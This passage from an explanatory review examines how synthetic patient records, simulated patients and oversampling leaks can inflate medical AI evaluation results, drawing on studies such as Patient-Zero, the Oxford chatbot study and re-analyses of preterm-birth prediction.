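Much of the missing data was realistic, since two-thirds of the pairs in the reference cohort were also missing. The team's overall measure was the average absolute difference from that cohort. It was 9.70 for the original benchmark and 30.69 for each of the two refinements, so the revisions meant to add realism roughly tripled it.

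The team does not break down the 30.69, but the table suggests two likely causes. First, the refinements nearly eliminated patients with no actionable row, who make up almost a third of the reference cohort, even though they brought missing data and actionable rows closer to the reference. An agent can conclude very little about those patients, and a benchmark without them cannot test whether the agent reports this. Second, the team reworded descriptions because it treated repetition as a sign of artificiality, yet the reference descriptions were just as repetitive. According to the paper's appendix, this is because the wording in systems of this kind normally belongs to the measure and is the same for every patient.

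The Oracle team sees no contradiction, because it treats a benchmark's internal realism and its closeness to a particular source as separate goals. This view has some merit, since the reference was only the first cohort available and another might look different. But when patients with no actionable row nearly disappeared, the team counted this as an improvement without asking how common such patients are in practice. A realism measure that rewarded closeness to the reference rate of 30.5% would have penalised the same change.

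The benchmark also had far fewer gaps in demographic details than the reference records. In an expanded sample of those records, 12% had no usable age, 12% had no known gender, 65% had no known race, and 64% had no known language. Many preventive measures apply only to certain ages, but an agent tested on the benchmark would rarely have to decide what to recommend to a patient whose age is missing.

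The agent also did worse after the revisions on a second task, in which it explains a gap and has to get its dates right. It handled dates correctly on 17 of 23 rows (74%) in the original benchmark and 12 of 22 (55%) in Refinement-B. The team had applied its utility floor only to the first task, so this drop did not count against the revision. With so few rows, the drop could easily be chance. If it is real, one possible explanation is that the revised rows are harder in a realistic way, because they contain more dates to interpret. On the reference cohort, the agent handled dates correctly on only 61% of 123 rows, although the team cautions that the set-ups differed.

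The other explanation is that the invented dates are confusing. The diabetic patient's revised record includes an HbA1c result from 11 March 2026, the day the test was due, but it also marks the test as not achieved and dates the last completed one a year earlier. An agent that failed on this record might not fail on a real one. Only people checking the agent's answers could distinguish between the two explanations, and the team names the lack of expert-labelled answers as its largest limitation.

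### Physicians who preferred the synthetic records

Doctors asked whether records look real may not notice that they are too tidy. *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that does not start from any patient's record. It takes a disease from medical reference works and draws a patient's age, income and habits from preset distributions. A language model then writes the symptoms, followed by the test results. At each stage, fixed rules and a language model check for inconsistencies, and the generator rewrites whatever fails. Lai and colleagues used it to produce 60,000 records covering 98 diseases.

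Senior physicians who did not know where the records came from rated the synthetic ones more complete than the real ones, with scores of 4.00 and 3.15 out of 5. Another table in the paper, based on ten ratings of each kind of record, has lower scores but a similar gap (3.00 to 2.20). One physician called the treatment plan in a real record very chaotic because the note omitted the name of the drug the patient had stopped for three days.

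The physicians also guessed whether a person or an AI had written each record. They attributed 75% of the real records and 61% of the synthetic ones to a person. According to Lai and colleagues, the physicians took completeness and a logical order as signs of a human author, and noise and gaps as signs of a machine. This is a serious weakness in any test that relies on fooling experts, because a generator can pass by being unrealistically neat if doctors expect human records to be tidier than most are.

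Automated scoring also favored the generated records. GPT-4.1 rated the Patient-Zero records 98% to 100% complete, depending on which language model wrote them. It rated real records from a Chinese medical database 91% complete and those from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American intensive care records, 45%. The low figure for MIMIC-IV may partly reflect a different style of record-keeping. Still, a developer who tuned a generator to raise this score would make its records less like those in both real collections. The real records in the physicians' comparison came from the Chinese database, which Lai and colleagues also list among the generator's sources of medical knowledge. That overlap may have made the two sets more alike.

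The consistency checks rejected two drafts that could have described real patients and might have misled a diagnostic model. In one, a 76-year-old man had "mild", localised bowel cancer with weight loss, tiredness and anaemia. The checker rejected this as too much illness for a mild case, although a localised bowel tumour can bleed enough to cause anaemia. In the other, a woman with early-stage cirrhosis felt bloated but had no fluid in her abdomen. The checker rejected this as a contradiction, although people feel bloated for many reasons.

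Clinicians' criticism made the records even tidier, as it had with NHS England's notes. The physicians marked down a meningitis record that listed fever among the symptoms but omitted it from the account of the illness, so Lai and colleagues added a check that key symptoms appear in both places.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge an "idealization bias" and say that its effect on models facing real clinical noise still needs study. They did test the records as training data. A language model's score on a set of medical exam questions rose from 61% to 85% after training on Patient-Zero, compared with 83.5% after training on real data. On a second set, the model scored 83% after training on Patient-Zero and 85.5% after training on real data. Each test had only 200 questions, so the small differences between the two kinds of training could be due to chance, and the synthetic records may have been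 about as useful as the real ones. But exam questions supply the relevant facts, so these results do not show how the model would handle a note that omits the name of a drug.

Lai and colleagues compared 200 synthetic patients with the frequencies in their own knowledge base and found no significant difference in age, income, smoking or six other characteristics. Since the generator draws patients from preset frequencies of this kind, the test mainly confirms that the sampling worked and provides only limited evidence that the synthetic population matches the real world. Lai and colleagues also caution against treating the match as equivalence to a real clinical population.

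### Missing deaths among synthetic cancer patients

Synthetic patients can resemble real ones at diagnosis but have unrealistic outcomes. Omnicuris, a medical education website, reports a July 2026 study by Catanuto and colleagues in the *European Journal of Surgical Oncology*. They trained a generative adversarial network on the records of more than 300,000 breast cancer patients from a US registry. The synthetic patients closely matched the real ones in features such as age and tumour stage, with a fidelity score of 0.916, but only 13.8% of them died during the study period, compared with 36.8% of the real patients. The hazard ratio was 0.369, meaning that at any given time synthetic patients died at a little over a third of the rate of real patients.

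Unlike Jang and colleagues, who used patients from a different hospital, Catanuto and colleagues compared the synthetic patients with the population the generator was trained on. The generator must therefore have failed to reproduce the deaths.

Such an error would be dangerous in a drug trial that used synthetic patients as its comparison group. Suppose a new drug cut the death rate among real patients by a quarter, from 36.8% to 27.6%. Compared with a synthetic group in which 13.8% died, the drug would appear to have doubled the death rate.

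The effects on a model trained on the synthetic patients would be harder to spot. Omnicuris reports that the synthetic data preserved the links between survival and features such as tumour grade, so the model might have a good AUROC on real patients while greatly underestimating their risk of death. A calibration check would expose the underestimate.

Other teams have reproduced survival well. *Synthetic Swedish Cancer Registry Data for Health Economic Research* describes synthetic versions of 370,137 patients with breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer. These kept the survival patterns of the originals, whichever method the researchers used. Another project created synthetic data based on 19,164 Americans with metastatic breast cancer. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *How AI is expediting clinical research*, analyses of the synthetic and real patients agreed strongly on survival.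 VJOncology's *AI-generated synthetic cohorts for metastatic breast cancer research* reports that the most faithful method was CART, which generates values with decision trees. Eddy Saad, one of the researchers, says in The ASCO Post's *Advancing clinical trials and decision making with synthetic real world data* that the synthetic patients should complement the original data, not replace them.

The choice of generator probably explains part of the disagreement. *Comparison of Synthetic Data Generation Techniques for Control Group Survival Data* used four methods to imitate the control groups of four cancer trials and compared median survival in the synthetic and real groups. CART, a method based on decision trees, did well on the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died. Between 89% and 98% of its synthetic medians, depending on the trial, fell within the real group's margin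 of error. In three of the trials, a random forest (also based on decision trees) made this time too short and a Bayesian network made it too long. An adversarial network produced medians that varied too widely from one synthetic group to the next.

Developers who rely on the usual fidelity scores may miss such errors. *Mimicking clinical trials with synthetic acute myeloid leukemia patients* used two generators to imitate 1,606 patients from four leukaemia trials, and both scored well on established measures of fidelity and usability. The researchers still caution that current generators of medical tables may fail to capture how patients' outcomes change during follow-up.

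## Simulated patients compared with real people

Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients, which are language models that play the part of a patient. The chatbot has to find out what is wrong by asking questions, so its score depends on how much the simulated patient reveals and how clearly. If simulated patients are more forthcoming than real patients, the test overstates how well the chatbot would work in practice.

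### How a simulated consultation works

Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MedDialogRubrics*, describe a test of this kind built at the Chinese company Ant Group. It has four parts.

1. The case file. The Patient-Zero generator produces a patient's record, and a language model then writes the patient's opening complaint. The test contains 5,200 such cases.
2. The simulated patient. A program splits the record into single facts, such as "headaches" and "two weeks". A language model answers questions from these facts, and if a reply contradicts one of them, the program blocks the reply and tells the model to correct it.
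3. The dialogue. The chatbot under test plays the doctor and decides what to ask.
4. The grader. Another language model checks the conversation against a list of questions that a competent doctor would ask. Language models drafted these lists from clinical guidelines, and clinical experts revised them.

The case file itself can hide a model's weaknesses. Gong and colleagues list the symptoms that each disease requires, and they revise or discard any case that lacks one. If the list for heart attack included chest pain, the model would never be tested on a heart attack patient with only nausea and tiredness. The simulated patient is also more consistent than many people, who may give one date for their first symptom and later give another.

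### When the patient volunteers the answer

Suppose a case file describes a 72-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner, hit her head on a cupboard door ten days ago, and has had a headache for three days. Together these facts suggest bleeding inside the skull.

A chatbot asks two simulated patients, both based on the same file, what is wrong. The first replies, "I've had a headache for three days. I take a blood thinner, and I hit my head on a cupboard ten days ago." Almost any chatbot would send her to hospital. The second replies, "I've had a headache since Tuesday. I think it's stress." She mentions the blood thinner only if asked about medicines, and the cupboard only if asked about injuries. A chatbot that asks about neither may recommend rest and a painkiller.

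With invented numbers, suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time when it learns the decisive fact and 20% of the time when it does not. If the patient volunteers the fact with probability *v*, and the chatbot otherwise draws it out with probability *q*, its accuracy is

0.95 − 0.75(1 − *v*)(1 − *q*).

When patients always volunteer the key fact, every chatbot scores 95%, however badly it asks questions. When patients never volunteer it, a chatbot that draws it out in 40% of conversations scores 50%, and one that draws it out in 80% scores 80%. A simulated patient that volunteers the fact therefore raises both scores and hides the difference between the two chatbots.

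In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in three commercial models in July 2026. In one case, a patient reports vomiting and blames food poisoning, but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. In the fixed-script version, the patient reveals this in the third message whatever the model asks, and all three models then recognised the danger.

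In another version, a language model played the patient and answered only the questions it received. The diabetes came up in one of six conversations before the researchers made the patient reveal the skipped insulin. In three of the six, the model giving advice had been told to ask key questions first, but the diabetes came up in one of the other three. The models did better on a case of calf pain, in which a long car journey that raised the risk of a blood clot came up in all six conversations.

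These results demonstrate the problem, but they come from too few conversations to show how common it is. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the patient and was also one of the three models tested, so shared habits may have affected some of the conversations.

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on the same cases. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

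Each of 1,298 adults in the UK worked through up to two scenarios between August and October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' list.

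The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers, Llama 3 in 99.2% and Command R+ in 90.8%. The models chose the right course of action in 64.7%, 48.8% and 55.5% of answers, respectively. In another experiment, GPT-4o played the participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
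|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but many participants left it out of their final answer. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Since one match was enough, their short lists may explain some of the gap between people and models.

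The simulated users reproduced little more than half of the fall in accuracy at naming conditions and none of the fall in accuracy at choosing a course of action. Their results also varied much less than those of real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated users chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none.

Inflated scores could still be useful if they rose and fell with people's scores. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line through the scores for the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too.

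| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated scores weakly predicted how well people chose an action and did not predict how well they named conditions. The slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, but even the upper ends of their ranges are well below 1. The analysis compares scenarios, and three chatbots are too few to show whether simulated users would rank chatbots correctly. Exam results also predicted people's performance poorly. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

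*Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study outside medicine, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Its participants, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each carried out four tasks with an AI agent.

The participants in the Oxford study acted out written scenarios and were not ill. A person with a real headache can say whether it is the worst they have ever had, but a participant knew only what the scenario said. Real patients may also be frightened or in pain. The study therefore shows that simulated users differ from people in the same role-play, but real patients might do better or worse than the participants.

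### Newer models and actual patients

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024 and say it is unclear whether newer models' higher benchmark scores would mean better results with real users. The conversations that Hua and colleagues ran in 2026 suggest that more medical knowledge would not be enough, because the models recognised the danger of the skipped insulin but rarely uncovered the diabetes. However, no members of the public took part in those conversations.

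Results from real patients are more encouraging. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor watched by video call. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons.

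Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Other doctors, who did not know which lists were AMIE's, rated AMIE's about as good as those of the patients' own clinicians, but rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

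AMIE's 90% isn't directly comparable with the Oxford figure of less than 34.5%, because the first measures what the chatbot listed and the second what people concluded. The closest Oxford equivalent to AMIE's figure is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. Some of the remaining difference may be because AMIE led the interview and chose questions to fill gaps in its information.

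The study also included only patients who had a single complaint, spoke English as their main language and used a computer, and it excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health problems. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. Many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, which may have drawn some of these diagnoses towards AMIE's.

Two people who began a conversation wanted help with something other than the problem on their booking. The researchers excluded both because one concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. A simulated patient whose case file contains one illness and a matching complaint would not bring up a different problem in this way.

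### Polite, orderly patients

Simulated patients also speak differently from real ones. For *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues built a Chinese dataset, Ch-PatientSim, from the records and conversations of 150 gastroenterology outpatients. They gave seven language models the patients' details and the real doctors' questions, then compared the models' replies with the recorded ones. The models' replies tended to be "polite, structured, and medically coherent", without the mood changes and personal turns of phrase of real patients.

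The models' wording overlapped little with the patients', but this is weak evidence by itself because two real patients with the same illness would also phrase their answers differently. The dataset is also less authentic than its origin suggests, because about three-quarters of its 591 cases appear to be expert-checked versions that a language model produced to balance the mix of personalities. That model, Qwen2.5-72B, was also one of the seven models tested and came closest to the reference wording. The comparison may therefore understate how much simulated patients differ from real ones.

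Jiang and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the model builds each reply in three stages. It first settles the medical facts, then adds the patient's personality and mood, and finally adjusts the wording to the patient's memory, understanding and fluency. This raised a small model's score for staying in character, as graded by another language model, from 3.75 to 3.91 out of 5.

By contrast, one study seems to show that people have trouble recognising simulated patients. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play 44 patients with respiratory problems. Fifty psychology undergraduates then judged 20 short pieces of dialogue, half with human replies and half with GPT-4o's. They correctly identified 81.2% of the human items but only 42% of GPT-4o's. The researchers note that 42% is below chance and conclude that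 the simulated patients were often indistinguishable from human ones.

However, the students may have preferred to answer "human". They gave that answer for 58% of GPT-4o's items and 81.2% of the human ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Half of the students had received a hint that computers tend to be more formal and avoid fillers such as "um". These students answered "human" for 48% of GPT-4o's items and 85% of the human ones. Without the hint, the figures were 68% and 78%.

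The human replies came from resident doctors acting as patients for medical students, although the paper's abstract says they came from real patients. A doctor playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and may give a more orderly account than a sick person would, which makes the simulated patients' task easier.

Models' replies differ measurably even from those of these actors. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same university, compared ten models with the actors. It used actors because their dialogues are easier to obtain than private conversations with patients. All ten models kept closer to the doctor's question than the actors did and used fewer interjections and fillers. Most also gave longer replies: the actors averaged 13 words and GPT-4o 12, but several models averaged more than 35. No model was the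 most human-like on every measure.

### Why sounding human is not enough

Both replies from the woman with the headache sound human, including the one that gives away the diagnosis. The chatbot's score depends on how often real patients would volunteer the same facts, which a judge cannot tell from reading one reply.

The recognition study also took the doctor's questions from existing transcripts. A chatbot chooses its own questions, and it may ask four at once or put them after a lot of advice. Hua and colleagues point out that a person who reads several reassuring paragraphs may close the chat before reaching the questions at the end. A simulated patient that always reads to the end and answers everything would hide this failure, even if its replies sounded natural.

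Some failures do not show in the patient's replies. In the Oxford study, for example, many people received a correct suggestion and then did not use it. To find out whether a simulated test predicts real use, researchers have to compare its scores with people's scores on the same cases, as Bean and colleagues did. A simulated patient that everybody mistakes for a person could fail that check while one with stilted language passes.

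### The case for simulated patients

Like other synthetic patients, simulated patients make testing safe, cheap and easy to repeat, whereas Brodeur and colleagues needed a doctor to watch every conversation with a real patient. Simulated patients can also help improve a system. Developers prepared AMIE for the Boston clinic using conversations with simulated patients and feedback from clinicians.

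Developers can also make simulated patients difficult on purpose. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with six adjustable kinds of difficulty, including poor memory, anxiety and limited knowledge of medical terms. A patient might forget when the pain started, call diabetes "sugar", or deny drinking alcohol until the doctor asks sympathetically. Because a language model told to act confused may invent symptoms, a second step checks replies against the patient's record and sends back any that contain fabrications.

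In one example, a chatbot had to diagnose a simulated 45-year-old woman who was having a heart attack. It reached the right diagnosis in six turns when she was cooperative, but the wrong one after 14 when she was forgetful and struggled with medical language. Across 300 cases and seven models, giving each patient two kinds of difficulty reduced diagnostic accuracy by 15 to 25 percentage points and made conversations 34% to 55% longer.

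Those figures do not estimate how much accuracy a chatbot would lose with real patients, because the loss depends on how much difficulty the developers add. Some of the loss may also come from errors in the simulation. When Mansouri and colleagues raised the difficulty from none to level 3 on a scale up to 4, the share of content in the simulated patients' replies that matched the record fell from 99.6% to 93.3%. But testing with difficult patients showed a difference between chatbots that a test with only cooperative patients would have missed. The smallest models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, lost 1.4 times as much accuracy as those with 70 billion or more.

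## Re-analyses and reviews of published results

Some researchers have rerun published studies with an error corrected or summarised many studies at once. One re-analysis, of research on predicting preterm birth, exposed the best-documented case of apparent progress caused by synthetic patients.

### Near-perfect prediction of preterm birth

A birth is preterm if it happens before 37 weeks of pregnancy. Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen can record the electrical activity of her uterus, and researchers hope to use these recordings to predict preterm births. A public database released in 2008 contains 300 recordings, each about half an hour long and from a different pregnancy. Only 38 of the births were preterm.

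Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies of these recordings, many with near-perfect results. They considered the evaluation sound in only three. Eight of the others used a subset of the recordings without justifying the choice, and two cut recordings into segments, which can put pieces of one recording in both the training and test data. The remaining eleven appeared to have added synthetic preterm patients before separating the training and test data.

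The three studies with sound methods had much weaker results. One achieved 89% accuracy on recordings for which always predicting a term birth would have been right 86% of the time. Another detected 68% of preterm births and correctly classified 71% of term births. The third raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.60 by adding a new measurement.

### How the leak works

With 262 term births and 38 preterm ones, SMOTE would have to create 224 synthetic preterm patients to make the groups equal. This is legitimate if the researchers set the test patients aside before creating the synthetic ones. Otherwise, information about the test patients leaks into the training data.

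An invented example with two measurements per woman, neither related to preterm birth, shows how.

1. Anna gave birth preterm and has readings of 2 and 9. Beth also gave birth preterm and has readings of 4 and 5. Carol gave birth at term and has readings of 3 and 9.
2. SMOTE moves a tenth of the way from Anna to Beth and creates a synthetic preterm patient with readings of 2.2 and 8.6.
3. The researchers then split the data at random. Anna goes into the test set, while Beth, Carol and the synthetic patient go into the training set.
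4. The model gives each test patient the label of the most similar training patient. For Anna this is the synthetic patient, at a distance of 0.45, so the model correctly predicts a preterm birth.
5. If the researchers had split the data first, SMOTE could not have used Anna's readings. The most similar training patient would have been Carol, at a distance of 1, and the model would have been wrong.

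In the real database, each preterm woman would be the starting point for about six synthetic patients. Many studies use ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. The chance that all six synthetic patients land in the same part as the woman they came from is about one in a million, so for nearly every preterm woman in the test data, the training data include synthetic patients generated from her. In addition, 224 of the 262 preterm cases used for testing are synthetic.

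Vandewiele and colleagues showed that the leak can produce a high score from random data. They generated 10,000 cases with five random measurements each and labelled 10% of them positive at random. A model reached an AUROC of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, 0.48 when they applied it after the split, and 0.49 without it.

### Eleven studies run again

Vandewiele and colleagues then rebuilt the eleven suspect studies. They programmed more than fifty kinds of measurement, and where a paper left out details, they filled them in as favourably as they could. The table shows AUROCs for the six studies that reported one for the whole database.

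| Type of model and year of study | Published | Rebuilt, synthetic patients added before the split | Rebuilt, added after the split | Rebuilt, no synthetic patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 2013 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, 2015 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, 2015 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, 2016 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
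| Neural network, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, 2018 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Oversampling after splitting the data into training and test sets, rather than before, lowered AUROC by 0.36 to 0.49 in six of the eleven studies. AUROC also fell in the other five, and none of the eleven scored above 0.62 when the split came first. Vandewiele and colleagues could approximate the published scores only by oversampling before the split. This is strong evidence that the original researchers did the same, though it remains an inference.

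When used correctly, the synthetic patients raised AUROC slightly in all eleven studies, by between 0.02 and 0.11. Trying 19 oversampling methods and tuning their settings brought the best AUROC to 0.65, which is still far too low for a model to guide care.

It is still unclear how well the recordings can predict preterm birth. Adetunji and Oyewusi (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, tested a logistic regression model with 92 measurements on the same 300 recordings and kept each woman's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. The AUROC was 0.493, no better than guessing. They also cite a study that separated the recordings properly and reached 0.74 to 0.78 with a neural network. The two studies processed the signals differently, so the recordings may contain useful information that the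 simpler model missed.

### Checking published scores by arithmetic

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a check that needs only the published numbers and is faster than rebuilding eleven studies. Kovács also worked on the preterm re-analysis.

The check uses the fact that patients come in whole numbers. If a model is tested once on 38 preterm births, it can detect 34 of them (89.5%) or 35 (92.1%), but it cannot have a sensitivity of 91%. Scores also constrain one another. With *p* preterm and *n* term births,

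accuracy = (*p* × sensitivity + *n* × specificity)/(*p* + *n*),

where specificity is the share of term births that the model classifies correctly.

One of the eleven preterm papers reported a sensitivity of 91.39%, a specificity of 97.33% and an accuracy of 94.47%. With the real 38 preterm and 262 term births, that sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 96.6%. The paper mentioned increasing the preterm group to 244 with synthetic patients but left unclear whether they were also used for testing. With 244 preterm births, the accuracy would be 94.47%, as published.

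The formula is only approximate here, because the paper's published scores were averages over five test sets whose make-up may have differed. Fazekas and Kovács therefore used a computer to try all 918 ways of distributing the real births over five test sets, and none could produce those scores. With 244 preterm births, they found a distribution that could. It is very uneven, with 1 preterm birth and 101 term births in one test set, so it proves only that the scores are possible. The close match from the simple formula is better evidence that the synthetic patients were in the test data.

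If a study fails the check, either its scores or the assumed method is wrong, but the check cannot show which. It also cannot test AUROC, and a study that passes may still be unsound. The check can still expose problems unrelated to synthetic data. Fazekas and Kovács applied it to the ten most-cited papers in a survey of skin lesion classification and could test seven. Two had no inconsistencies, three had a few that may be typing errors, and two had more serious ones, though one of these had used an unusual definition of its scores.

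### Leakage and masking in the same study

Leakage is a different problem from a generator leaving out a form of disease. In the preterm studies, all 38 preterm women remained in the data after SMOTE was applied. Splitting the data before generating synthetic records prevents leakage, but it cannot restore a form of disease that the generator left out.

A single study can have both faults. Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, re-analysed a 2024 paper that reported 99% accuracy in identifying heart disease from a US health survey. About 8% of the 306,939 people in the cleaned data had heart disease. The original team had balanced the groups with SMOTE-ENN before splitting the data. The table shows accuracy.

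| Model | Published | Rebuilt, resampled before the split | Rebuilt, resampled after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 99% | 92% | 77% |
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| Random forest | 94% | 95% | 84% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 85% | 68% |

The model with the highest published score, *k*-nearest neighbours, came third after the correction, so a developer who trusted the published ranking would have picked the wrong model. *k*-nearest neighbours classifies each person by the most similar people in the training data, only two in this case, so synthetic near-copies raised its score a great deal.

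In its second step, SMOTE-ENN deletes records whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the other group. If SMOTE first made the groups equal in size, there would have been about 565,000 records. The published study had 472,485, so the second step would have deleted roughly 90,000. Because this happened before the data were split, these ambiguous cases were missing from the test set too. The 99% therefore probably reflects masking as well as leakage.

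The drop in accuracy does not measure the size of either fault, however, because about half of the people in the inflated test had heart disease, compared with 8% in the corrected one. A program that declared everybody healthy would be about 92% accurate on the corrected test, better than all four models. Eltawil and colleagues would have given a clearer comparison by reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

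### Recent papers still make the error

Many researchers still oversample before splitting. Of the 110 applications of resampling that Intharah and colleagues read in full, 46 made this error and another 23 did not say whether they had. After adjusting for the number of papers in each period, they estimate that 37% of applications make the error (uncertainty range 26% to 48%). The papers come from many fields, so the rate in medicine alone could differ. Among those published since 2024, 13 of 39 made the error, compared with 22 of 42 in 2021 to 2023, but the samples are too small to establish a trend. Reporting has improved more clearly, as 21 of the 39 recent papers said that they had resampled only the training data, compared with 10 of the 42 earlier ones.

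Intharah and colleagues also found eight studies that compared resampling before and after the split, and all eight found that resampling before it inflated scores. The size of the effect depends on the model. In *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, which classifies social media posts, the leak came from both oversampling and cutting posts into pieces before the split. Removing the leak lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.67 for XGBoost, a flexible model, but only from 0.69 to 0.66 for logistic regression.

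Applying SMOTE before the train-test split does not always inflate results. *Lung cancer risk prediction using interpretable ensemble models* reports a model that was 93.8% accurate with SMOTE before the split and 95.7% accurate with SMOTE after it. The model's AUROC was above 0.98 both ways, so a leak had little room to raise it. The two versions used different test sets, which may explain the small difference in accuracy.

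Some researchers know that applying SMOTE before splitting the data causes leakage, yet still treat it as a reasonable option. *Monte Carlo Gradient Boosted Trees for Cancer Staging* presents this order as one of two strategies, lists its advantages, and names leakage among its risks. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers models for appendicitis in children, warns that related leaks, such as selecting variables before the split, are common and often cannot be detected from the published description.

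Preterm-birth researchers have become more aware of data leaks, but leaks are still hard to avoid. In *Empirical mode decomposition and interpretable machine learning for preterm birth classification*, Tilakarathna, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) used no oversampling and kept all segments of a recording together. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.82 on a different public dataset. But the 26 recordings in that dataset came from 18 pregnancies, and the dataset doesn't show which recordings belong to the same pregnancy. The model may therefore have been tested on women whose other recordings were in its training data.

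### A review of 160 imaging studies

The broadest recent summary of synthetic images is *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, by Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (*JMIR AI*, October 2026). They reviewed 160 studies that trained diagnostic or follow-up models on synthetic images, and calculated how much each measure changed when developers added synthetic images to real ones.

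| Measure | Median change with synthetic images added |
|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged patients who are sick) | +7.8% |
| F1 | +5.5% |
| Sensitivity | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| AUROC | +4.0% |
| Specificity | +1.5% |
| Dice overlap | +1.2% |

These are relative changes, so a 4% improvement would raise an AUROC of 0.800 to 0.832. Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones, with a median fall of 10.2% in Dice overlap. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues suggest that outlining a tumour or organ may require more exact boundaries than generated images provide, but their review did not test this.

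Only 50 of the 160 studies (31%) had people assess the images. The most common task was to tell real images from synthetic ones, which does not show whether the synthetic images include the full range of a disease. Another 63 studies assessed image quality with automated measures alone, and 47 used neither method.

The reviewers judged 60 studies (38%) to have a low risk of bias, 67 to raise some concerns and 33 to raise high concern. They wrote their own criteria because no validated tool existed for such studies. Before discussing their ratings, the two raters agreed only 55% of the time, so different raters might have reached a figure other than 38%.

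The most frequent weakness was incomplete data and statistics, which raised high concern in 79 studies. The reviewers also had concerns about how well some studies separated the data used for generation and validation. Without that separation, a generator may learn from the test patients' scans and add close imitations of them to the training set, the same kind of leak that SMOTE can cause.

### What the medians can and cannot show

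A median improvement of 4% means that at least half of the comparisons showed an improvement of 4% or more. A developer who adds synthetic images may get a different result, because the comparisons involve different diseases, scanners, generators and amounts of data.

Every comparison also counted equally, whatever the size of its test set, and one study could supply several. Suppose one study reports nine comparisons, each showing an 8% gain, and eight other studies each report one comparison showing no gain. The median is then 8%, although eight of the nine studies found no benefit. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues warn that their medians are descriptive summaries, not estimates of cause and effect.

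The medians compare real plus synthetic images with real images alone, so they cannot show whether a generator works better than simpler methods such as rotating or flipping the real images. They also combine studies at low and high risk of bias, and would include any results affected by leaks.

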